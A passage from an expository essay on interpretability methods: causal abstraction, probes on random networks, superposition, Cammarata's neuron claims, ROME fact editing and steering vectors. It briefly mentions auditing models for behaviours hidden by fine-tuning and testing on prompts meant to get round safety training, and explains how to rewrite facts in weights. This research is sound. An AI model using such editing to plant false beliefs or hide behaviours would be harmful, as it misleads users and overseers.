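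In this case the swaps did help. When Méloux and colleagues searched the same network for algorithms, they found that in every match with an IIA of 1, Q computed "both" or "not both", as in the second interpretation. But four of the 56 formulas for XOR passed the test, in 12 different placements. These counts overstate the variety, because the four formulas reduce to two if those that differ only by exchanging the labels 0 and 1 are counted as the same, and one of the two checks the same condition twice. That still leaves two algorithms, and the step that computes "neither" could be in P or in a third neuron.

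### Maps that do the work themselves

Language models seldom store a piece of information in one neuron, so researchers usually look for it in directions that involve many neurons. They apply an invertible function, called the alignment map, to all the activations of a layer, swap some of the resulting coordinates, and then apply the inverse function to get back to ordinary activations. The alignment map is usually a rotation, trained to make the IIA as high as possible, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows complicated non-linear functions.

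Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs it. The proof needs five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
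- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the steps of the algorithm in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer for every input.

These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues showed that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs in practice.

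The theorem holds because, under the second assumption, a layer's activations determine the input. A complicated enough map can therefore compute any variable of any algorithm from those activations and put it in its own coordinate. After a swap, the inverse map has the original input and the variable's new value. From these it can compute the algorithm's answer and output activations that make the later layers produce that answer. The IIA is then perfect, but we learn almost nothing about the network from it, because the map itself computes the algorithm.

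Sutter and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone. The right answer is "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate variable, which records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, they got an IIA of 100% on language models with random weights, which can't do the task and so aren't covered by the theorem. With rotations, the IIA for a model with 410 million weights rose roughly in step with its ability to do the task.

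The theorem shows that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it from a limited number of examples. The non-linear map did badly when the test sentences contained names missing from the training sentences, apparently because it had memorised a good deal about particular names. It therefore seems useful to require also that a map work on inputs unlike those used to find it.

### A microprocessor as a test case

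A method of explanation is hard to judge when nobody knows the right answer. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tested the methods of neuroscience on something people had designed, the MOS 6502 processor, which was used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari games console. Other researchers had already photographed the chip and reconstructed the connections between its 3,510 transistors, well enough to simulate it running Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

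An engineering student can explain this chip at several levels. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and sends numbers from small stores called registers to a unit that does arithmetic. That unit contains adders made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether standard analyses would produce anything like this description.

"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" describes an experiment that disabled transistors in a simulated microprocessor one at a time to see whether each of three video games would still start. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, and disabling any of 1,565 others had no effect. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a careless researcher could have concluded that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong. These transistors actually do simple jobs, such as helping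 to add numbers, that one game needed when it started and the others didn't.

Other methods also found patterns that didn't explain much. The activity of five transistors depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of them had any direct role in setting it. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these rhythms were a by-product of the computation. A statistical test of how regions influence one another identified some connections correctly, but missed the obvious influence of the accumulator, a store, on the registers. A method that summarises the activity of all the transistors in a few components did recover the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing, but Jonas and Kording pointed out that even this reveals little about how the processor processes information.

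We should be careful about applying this to neural networks, because the experiment tested neuroscientists' methods from before 2017, and only while the games were starting up. Jonas and Kording thought disabling transistors would have been more informative if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. Interpretability researchers can choose their inputs in this way, and Nanda and colleagues studied a network that did only one thing. But the experiment does show that complete data is not enough to understand a system. Jonas and Kording could record every transistor and disable any they liked, which is about the same access researchers have to a neural network, and they still couldn't recover the chip's design.

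### Networks that have learned nothing

The opposite test is to apply a method to something that has no mechanism of the relevant kind and check that the method finds none. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In the standard analysis, some brain regions appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested so many regions that some matched the pictures by chance, and it did not correct for this.

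*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for BERT, an early language model, with its weights replaced by random numbers. Researchers often look for information in a network by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of the input from the network's activations. Probes trained on the random network's activations could tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones much better than chance, even though the network had learned nothing about films or language.

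This is probably because random layers scramble the input without destroying the information in it. A word like "dreadful" still leaves a recognisable trace in the activations, and the probe learns to associate that trace with the property. We can't conclude from a probe's success that the network computed the property or uses it.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found the same problem with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features from a large dictionary. They trained autoencoders on the activations of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of copies with random weights. A separate language model described each feature in words, and they measured how well it could use the description to tell where in a text the feature was active. The trained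 and random versions of the largest model got similar scores. Only a control in which the same word produced a different random vector every time scored close to chance.

These descriptions can be accurate. If a feature of a random network is active only on the word "bank", a description that says so is true, but it describes the text more than anything the network has learned. Heap and colleagues found that features of the random networks tended to respond to one or a few particular words. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. The usual score didn't reflect this difference. Heap and colleagues don't claim that sparse autoencoders find nothing real in trained models, and they mention earlier work that found a clear difference between trained and random networks, including a study of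 models trained on chess games.

### What it would cost to choose

One response to Sutter and colleagues is to allow only simple alignment maps, such as rotations. A rotation can't do much calculation of its own, so a good match is better evidence about the network. But this assumes that the network stores the relevant information linearly, which may be part of what the researcher wants to find out. There is evidence that some networks store information non-linearly, and in those cases the researcher may miss a real mechanism. Sutter and colleagues also found that even rotations sometimes gave a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the rotations had learned some of the task. They concluded that researchers must weigh a map's simplicity against its accuracy case by case, and offered no general rule for doing so.

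Random networks make a cheap test that would have caught several of these errors. A researcher makes a number of copies of the network with random weights, applies the method to each, and counts how many score at least as well as the real network. The p-value, which is roughly the probability of such a good score if training had made no difference, is

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

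Twenty copies are enough to get below the usual threshold of 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test with 100 copies. For film reviews, no layer of the trained BERT did significantly better than the random copies, although the gap widened in later layers. Another model's activations predicted the latitude and longitude of places. The vectors for the place names already accounted for about 45% of the variation before any processing. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, but the later layers of the trained model did clearly better than the random ones.

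The test can also mislead in the other direction, because a trained network may well use information that was already present in the word vectors, and a comparison with random layers doesn't count that. The test is also easy to pass. All 24 interpretations of the XOR circuit could beat a random network, which would leave us no closer to choosing one.

A more ambitious proposal in the same paper is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a statement of how uncertain it is. Researchers would first say which questions about the network the explanation has to answer, what kinds of explanation they are considering, and how they measure mistakes. Suppose q is a question, such as what the network would output if we set a certain activation to zero, and D measures the distance between the true answer and the one that explanation e gives. The quality of the explanation is its average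 error over all the questions:

L(e) = average over q of D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e)

The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the smallest possible L. IIA equals 1 − L when the questions are all the interchange interventions and each answer counts as 0 if right and 1 if wrong.

The paper illustrates this with two neurons, A and B, that both copy the same input, which is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if either neuron is 1. If we delete B, the output is still always right, so A alone looks like a complete explanation. B alone also looks complete if we delete A, and so does the pair, so deleting neurons doesn't show which of the three is right. But if we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the output becomes 1, which the explanation with only B fails to predict. Setting B to 1 instead rules out the explanation with only A, which leaves the pair.

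Here it was obvious which interventions to add, but in a large network the backup routes may work only in certain contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would reveal them. Collecting more data on the same questions doesn't help. An honest report would then have to give every explanation that fits, which is less satisfying than a single diagram and less useful to someone deciding where to intervene. The proposal also leaves researchers free to choose questions that favour the explanation they like, as long as they say so.

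Scientists in other fields often face several theories that fit the same data, and they prefer those with what philosophers call explanatory virtues. These include being simple, covering many cases with few assumptions, and being hard to alter without ruining the fit. Ayonrinde and Jaburi have developed criteria like these for mechanistic interpretability. Such criteria would let us reject an XOR algorithm that checks the same condition twice if a shorter one fits equally well.

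But the virtues don't always single out one explanation. In the system with two copying neurons, the explanations with only A and only B are equally simple, and no reasonable preference could favour either because the neurons are interchangeable. Both are also simpler than the correct explanation, which includes both neurons. In the XOR networks, Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation either, and they doubted that one extra neuron was a good reason to dismiss a completely different account. Training also doesn't necessarily produce mechanisms that people find simple. Networks trained on modular addition have learned to use trigonometry, which someone looking for the simplest method would probably not have considered.

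The remaining option is to accept more than one explanation. This is easy when they describe different levels. An account of the microprocessor in terms of adders doesn't compete with one in terms of transistors, and an engineer may need both. But Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations at the same level and with the same purpose, so distinguishing levels doesn't resolve the conflict over P and Q.

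A pragmatist could still accept any explanation that predicts the network's behaviour and lets us change it. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, for example, describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions, and physicists use whichever is more convenient. Explanations of a network are not always equivalent in this way. Someone who explained the two copying neurons by A alone would predict every normal output correctly, but if they deleted A to stop the behaviour, B would still produce it. Researchers have seen the same thing in language models, where deleting an apparently important component sometimes changes little because others compensate for it. An explanation that omits the backup could therefore mislead a developer who wants to remove a dangerous behaviour.

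## The neuron that responded to cats and cars

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability start-up Goodfire, challenged an account of neurons that he had helped to establish six years earlier at OpenAI. Much of the dispute is about InceptionV1, an image network that Google researchers published in 2014. It sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) tried to understand this network's design one neuron at a time. To find out what a neuron responds to, they looked at the photographs that activated it most. They also started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the neuron's activation was as high as possible. Many neurons detected something recognisable, such as a curve or a dog's head.

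Researchers could interpret some of the connections too. One neuron detects cars using three neurons in the previous layer, which detect windows, car bodies and wheels. Each neuron takes input from a small patch of the layer before it, so its weights for any one input form a small grid. The car neuron's weights for windows are positive at the top of the grid and negative at the bottom, while its weights for wheels are positive at the bottom. It is therefore most active when there are windows above wheels.

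Other neurons were harder to understand. One responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. If a later neuron has a large positive weight for the cat-and-car neuron, we can't tell from the weight whether the later neuron detects cats or cars. Olah and colleagues could still list the different cases and reason about the circuits to some extent, but they considered polysemantic neurons a major challenge. They hoped researchers could "unfold" a network into pure features or train networks without polysemantic neurons.

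Olah and colleagues also found a clue about why these neurons exist. In the layer after the car detector, the car feature seemed to spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. The researchers thought the network was storing "car" as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it, and called this superposition.

### How three features fit into two numbers

Suppose a network has room for only two numbers but needs to record three features, A, B and C, each of which is either present (1) or absent (0). It could use one number for A, the other for B, and drop C. Or it could give the three features directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart:

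A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To store several features at once, the network adds their directions together. To read a feature, it multiplies the stored vector by that feature's direction, coordinate by coordinate, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only A is present, the stored vector is (1, 0). Reading A gives 1. Reading B gives 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 0.87 = −0.5, which becomes 0, and C comes out the same way. All three readings are right, but errors appear when several features are present together:

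| Features present | Stored vector | Reading of A | Reading of B | Reading of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whether storing all three features is better than dropping C depends on how often they occur together. Suppose each is present with probability p, independently of the others. If the network drops C, its average squared error is p. If it stores all three, the total squared error is 0.5 when two are present and 3 when all three are, for an average of 1.5p² + 1.5p³. When p is 0.01, dropping C gives an error of 0.01, while storing all three gives about 0.00015, roughly 66 times less. Dropping C is better when p is above about 0.46. A network can therefore store more features than it has neurons with little error, as long as few of them are present at once.

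The possible gain grows quickly with the number of neurons. According to *what are polysemantic neurons*, n neurons can hold only n features if each feature has its own neuron, but roughly exp(C·n) if features may overlap, where C is a constant that depends on how much overlap we allow. If C were 0.01, 1,000 neurons could hold about 22,000 features, and 2,000 could hold about 485 million.

If the two numbers in our example were neurons, both would look polysemantic, since the first changes with all three features and the second with B and C. *Toy Models of Superposition*, on the Transformer Circuits Thread (2022), showed that small networks learn arrangements like this, with the caveat that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

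Superposition also isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose two neurons store two features, in the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). These directions are at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and there are no more features than neurons. Yet both neurons respond to both features. So when researchers observe a polysemantic neuron, superposition is only one hypothesis about the cause.

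### Sparse autoencoders

If the superposition account is right, single neurons are the wrong parts to study, and researchers have to recover the directions in which the network stores its features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes a vector x of the original network's activations and computes a strength for each of m features, where m is usually much larger than the number of neurons:

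f = max(0, Wx + b)

It then rebuilds x as well as it can by adding up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + c

Training adjusts W, b, c and the directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a very large number of activation vectors:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between x and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the active features' strengths multiplied by λ. The directions have a fixed length, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty just by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. A large dictionary could rebuild x in countless ways, but the penalty pushes training toward using only a few features for each x. This is what we would want if the original network stores many features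 and uses few at a time.

But the penalty also affects which features the autoencoder finds. In our example, the stored vector is (0.5, 0.87) when A and B are both present. Rebuilding it from A and B takes two strengths of 1, so the penalty is 2λ. A single dictionary entry that points at (0.5, 0.87) could rebuild it with one strength of 1, so the penalty would be only λ. If A and B often occur together, training may therefore create a feature for the pair, even if the original network doesn't use one.

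*Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) cited the cat-and-car neuron to show why neurons are not natural units for human understanding, and turned to learned features instead. In the small language model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. In July 2024 Chris Olah, by then at Anthropic, wrote on the Transformer Circuits Thread that a year earlier he would have called superposition the most important open problem in the field. By this time many researchers chose their tools on the assumption that superposition was real, and no longer treated it as a conjecture about a few dog neurons.

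Heap and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders produced features with plausible descriptions even for networks with random weights. Two dictionaries trained on the same model may also contain different features. These were warning signs about the method for untangling features, but most people still thought the features were tangled together in neural networks.

### Cammarata's second look

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata now thinks that he and much of the field misread the evidence. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

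The simplest part of Cammarata's argument concerns the supposed car circuit. If the network stores the car feature in the dog neurons for later use, some later neuron has to combine those dog neurons in the right proportions to recover it. Cammarata says none does. He now regards the circuit as ordinary generalisation. It was the only example that *Zoom In* showed and the only one he ever saw, and he knows of nobody who has published a second. The lack of a second example is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the field stopped studying individual neurons and so was less likely to find one. Researchers have also reported other signs of superposition in language models, so a defender of the idea does not have to rely on InceptionV1.

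Cammarata now believes the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. If so, the neuron detects a single feature, and it looked polysemantic because researchers described the photographs by the objects in them.

He also went back to InceptionV1's last layer, where the original researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret. He blames the network's design, which made its later layers "overflow", and weak tools that made the problem look worse. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, with the kinds of changes newer networks use to help deep layers learn. He reports that 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and could interpret all of them. In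 the small ones, a single car neuron covers many kinds of car, while the large ones have separate neurons for specific kinds. Under the superposition account, we would instead expect a network short of neurons to pack unrelated things together.

This is good evidence that an image network of this kind can work without superposition. It is less direct evidence about the original InceptionV1, which is a different network with different weights. To investigate the original, Cammarata retrained its design and followed the least interpretable neurons he could find through training. He says they began responding to related features rather than arbitrary new ones.

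He calls this pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts by detecting one thing, then comes to detect related things, and then things related to those. His example is a neuron in a language model that began by detecting the letters "iy". It came to detect "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would reasonably call it polysemantic, since it responds to both a pair of letters and a phrase about home repairs, but the steps in between show how the two are related.

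The idea appeared in a paper on image neurons that Cammarata worked on in 2021, but he had not yet watched neurons develop during training. He says this is now easier to do, and that the pattern holds everywhere he has looked.

Almost any two things can be called "related" if we look long enough for something they share, and a researcher who already believes that a neuron has one job will look longer. A training history like the one for "iy" is better evidence than a resemblance somebody notices afterwards, because the order of the steps is a fact about the network. For neurons without such a history, researchers could mix pairs of things that real neurons respond to with random pairs, and count how many of each kind a rater calls related.

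### Neurons in language models

Cammarata makes a similar claim about language models, but interpreting the numbers takes more care. In many recent models, including Alibaba's open model Qwen3-32B, a neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs. It passes one, the gate, through a function that is close to zero for strongly negative values, then multiplies the result by the other sum. The product is the neuron's activation, which can be positive or negative. The neuron multiplies a fixed vector by this activation and adds it to the residual stream, so positive and negative activations have opposite effects on the stream. Researchers therefore count the two signs separately, as the neuron's two poles.

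From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2–4%. In 2023, OpenAI published results from an automated project he had started there. By the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of neurons in the language model it studied were interpretable. The two figures come from different models, tools and definitions, so we can't use the difference to measure progress.

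The essay warns that the 90% depends on how weak an activation has to be before the researcher ignores it. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, but its weak activations also cover other voyages and steam engines. The figure also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether the same idiom in two languages counts once or twice. The tools can also make a neuron's jobs look less related than they are. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool covered only the text before each activation and missed that the next word was often "boat". When Cammarata looked more closely, and only at strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures, but he says these samples were fairly small. He advises against treating any single score as precise.

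Goodfire published a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November. In it, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) conclude that neurons are sparse and that short descriptions can capture what they do and predict when they will be active. They tested the descriptions by using them to detect text that activates a neuron, simulate its activations and write new text that should activate it. They also grouped each neuron's activations by the earlier components that caused them. Most neurons had only one such group, but some had a rare second one. For example, a neuron for Colorado occasionally responds to tornadoes.

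The sparsity measurements come from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many blocks of neurons and uses only some of them on each token. Keeping the most active 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the blocks in use, about 7.8%, and setting the others to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, so most of the neurons were contributing little on any given token.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights, and measured how many neurons each had to keep for the loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. In all four families of ordinary, "dense" models, larger models needed a smaller share. In Google's Gemma 3 family it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed per token went up, and the largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many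 as the smallest. This doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons have one job. It does mean that in a larger model someone has to follow many more neurons to explain a single token.

Support also came from outside Goodfire. Shone and Dunlap (2026) worked in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, whose earlier work had done much to turn researchers towards autoencoders. Their paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examines what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about password-cracking software and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the evangelist. An automatic description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

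In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This claim is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still add different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a researcher can still work out how the model recalls it, but only by looking at many neurons together.

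### Labelling neurons and explaining behaviour

The essay was an immediate success in the industry. *Explosive Document Claims That AI Is Not What We Think* (Landymore, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised it and that an OpenAI researcher called it a "major moment in scientific history". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

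Several other researchers quoted by MIT Technology Review were less impressed, according to a summary in *Media Monitor*. Chris Potts of Stanford University thought that the essay was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who led the work on modular addition, found it interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and thought that the essay would give the public an unrealistic idea of the field.

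The companion paper, which appeared after Potts made his criticism, gives the claim about neurons a firmer basis than a hunch. Hilton's objection is harder to answer with more data of the same kind. His 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because a label for a neuron is much less than an explanation of what the model does. Even in the modular addition network, explaining the answers required knowing what the attention heads and output weights did as well as what the neurons computed. Hilton's organisation wants explanations that let someone calculate how often a network will fail, which a list of labels alone doesn't allow.

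Small gaps in the labels also add up. Suppose a computation runs through 50 neurons, and each has a 3% chance of being one nobody understands. If these chances are independent, the probability that we understand all 50 is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22%. Even if we understood all 50, we would have to work out how they interact.

People had already raised this kind of doubt about autoencoders. *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* questions the assumption that a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe a model. A catalogue of neurons is easier to obtain and is tied to parts the network actually has, but the same doubt applies to it. Cammarata accepts some of this, and told MIT Technology Review that some readers had taken his claims too far and that the importance of combinations of neurons is still an open question.

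A better test would be whether the labels help anyone predict what a model will do. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests asking whether an explanation tells us more about the model's behaviour than we could learn by reading the prompt. The test should include unfamiliar material, such as nonsense text, patterns the model has to learn on the spot, and prompts designed to get round its safety training. A neuron that seems to have one function in ordinary text may have another in these cases, which are also where developers most need a warning.

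There is some evidence that the labels are useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in a model. A developer could use neurons this way without being able to explain most of what the model does.

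### Six years on one circuit

No one seriously challenged the superposition account in this way from 2020 to 2026, although its first example was a single circuit in one image network. One reason is that the account was plausible. Its mathematics correctly shows that three features can fit into two numbers if they seldom occur together. It also explained why neurons were so hard to read, and it came with a tool for dealing with the problem. Researchers who used the tool mostly looked at the dictionaries it produced, so they had few occasions to check whether anything read the car feature out of the dog neurons.

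The observations from 2020 have held up better than the explanation. Nobody disputes that the neuron responded to cat faces and car fronts, or that a neighbouring neuron detected cars by combining windows and wheels.

Cammarata's interpretation is only two months old, and much of the evidence for it comes from his own company. It may also depend on how engineers build networks. He says InceptionV1 became readable as a side effect of changes that engineers made to help deep layers learn. If he is right, a future change made for unrelated reasons could make neurons hard to read again.

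## Editing facts and steering behaviour without a full explanation

A language model that completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle" must get the answer from its weights, because the prompt doesn't contain it. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tried to find where in the model this happens, and then to change the answer.

### Causal tracing

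Their main subject was GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, which they ran three times on each prompt. In the first run the model read the prompt normally, and they recorded every activation. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model usually lost the answer. In the third they added noise again but put back one vector from the first run, at one token and one layer. If this brings back the right answer, the restored vector carries information that the answer depends on. They called the method causal tracing. With p for the probability of the right answer, it measures two quantities:

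total effect = p(normal) − p(noise)

indirect effect = p(noise, one vector restored) − p(noise)

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, brought back 8.7 points. This effect in the middle layers was a new finding. Restoring vectors in late layers at the end of the prompt also had a large effect, as expected, because the model is about to answer there.

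Each layer of a transformer contains attention heads and a block of neurons, so Meng and colleagues measured their effects separately. At the last token of the subject, the neurons had an effect of up to 6.6 points and the attention heads only 1.6. Restoring the lowest layers no longer helped when they held the later blocks of neurons at their noisy values. They concluded that blocks of neurons in the middle layers add facts about the subject to the residual stream, and that attention heads in higher layers copy this information to the end of the prompt.

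### Rewriting one fact

To test this, Meng and colleagues tried to change a fact by editing a single matrix. In a block of neurons, the first of two matrices computes the neurons' activations, and the second, W, turns them into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. The researchers treated W as a memory, in which the activations for "Space Needle" are a key k and the output Wk is the value stored under that key.

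The edit needs a key and a new value. For the key, k\*, they averaged the activations over short random texts that ended with the subject's name. They found the new value, v\*, by adjusting a vector until the model gave the desired answer, such as "Paris", while its completions of "Space Needle is a" stayed about the same. They then changed the matrix:

W_new = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

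The matrix C, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which keys the memory usually receives. Including it keeps the damage to other memories as small as possible. The edit is called a rank-one change because it moves every output along the same direction, by an amount that depends on the key. This gives the method its name, Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME.

Suppose C has no effect, the key for the Space Needle is (1, 0), the stored value is (2, 0) and we want (0, 3). The edit adds (−2, 3) to the output for that key. A landmark with the key (0, 1) keeps its old value, but the edit has an unintended effect on a landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8). Its key overlaps with the Space Needle's, so its value changes by 0.6 × (−2, 3) = (−1.2, 1.8).

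Meng and colleagues tested the method on thousands of false statements. An edit should make the new answer more probable than the true one, even when the prompt is reworded, and should not change answers about similar subjects.

| GPT-2 XL | New answer preferred | Also when reworded | Similar subjects still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
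| Fine-tuning with a limit on the change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning did well on one of the last two tests and badly on the other, while ROME did well on both. After an edit that made medicine Pierre Curie's field, the model wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine. It still described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as working in astronomy, the same mistake it had made before the edit.

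### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues found that, averaged over many facts, the middle layers had the largest tracing effects and edits there generalised best. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, asked whether tracing also identifies the best layer to edit for each individual fact. If it does, a fact that tracing locates in layer 5 should be easier to edit there than in layer 17, and the reverse should hold for a fact located in layer 17.

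They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect as the share of the probability lost to noise that was recovered by restoring activations in five neighbouring layers at a time. In one of their examples, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 normally and 0.001 with noise. If restoring some activations had raised it to 0.4, the tracing effect would have been (0.4 − 0.001) / (0.923 − 0.001), or about 0.43. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine different layers and measured how far each edit raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

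At layer 6, which ROME usually edits in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

One possible explanation is that tracing had little to predict, because average success was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tried except the last. But they got similar results when they measured whether edits held up under rewording and whether they damaged facts about similar subjects, when they used other editing methods, and when they tried to erase or strengthen a fact instead of replacing it. Tracing helped most in an artificial task in which they trained the model to give the right answer despite the noise, but it still explained only about 3% more of the variation.

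They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that only some of them do. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer can override what others have added. Similarly, an electrician can stop a furnace by closing its gas valve, but this doesn't show where the house's temperature is measured. Causal tracing may correctly identify where a model carries a fact without showing where to intervene. A successful edit is also weak evidence for where a fact is stored, unless the researcher shows that the same edit fails elsewhere. Many earlier studies had used edits to confirm claims about location.

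### Facts that follow from the edited one

If someone edits a model to name Trump instead of Biden as president of the United States, its answer for the First Lady should change too, while its answers for the capital and the currency should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses this example to separate the facts that an edit should change from those it shouldn't. Rewording the prompt doesn't test whether the right facts changed, because a model can give the new answer to many phrasings without updating the facts that follow from it.

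*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) introduced RippleEdits, a set of tests for this, and found that prominent editing methods often failed them. Better methods have improved some scores much more than others. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for three newer methods, MEMIT, AlphaEdit and SUIT, on 100 edits about well-known subjects. With AlphaEdit and SUIT, the new fact always carried over to other names for the same subject. But the three methods scored only 19%, 21% and 26% on questions about what logically follows from the new fact, and all three scored zero on one of two kinds of question that combine it with another fact.

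ROME's edits also work in only one direction. An edit that stores "The Space Needle is Seattle's iconic landmark" doesn't store "Seattle's iconic landmark is the Space Needle", so changing both takes two edits.

*Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) proposes that an edit spreads to other facts because the model stores them in similar weights, whether or not they are logically related. This resembles the landmark with the key (0.6, 0.8), whose value changed only because its key overlapped with the edited one. A statement and its negation may use similar weights, so an edit can shift both in the same direction. The same fact in another language may use different weights, so the edit may not change it.

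The method that did best on RippleEdits in 2023 stated the new fact in the prompt and left the weights unchanged. It relied on the model to infer the consequences.

### Steering vectors

Editing changes weights permanently, while steering changes activations as the model runs. A researcher collects texts that show some property, such as mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge, and texts that don't, and records the activations h at one layer for each. The steering vector is the difference between the two averages, and the researcher adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes:

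v = average of h over texts with the property − average of h over texts without it

h_new = h + αv

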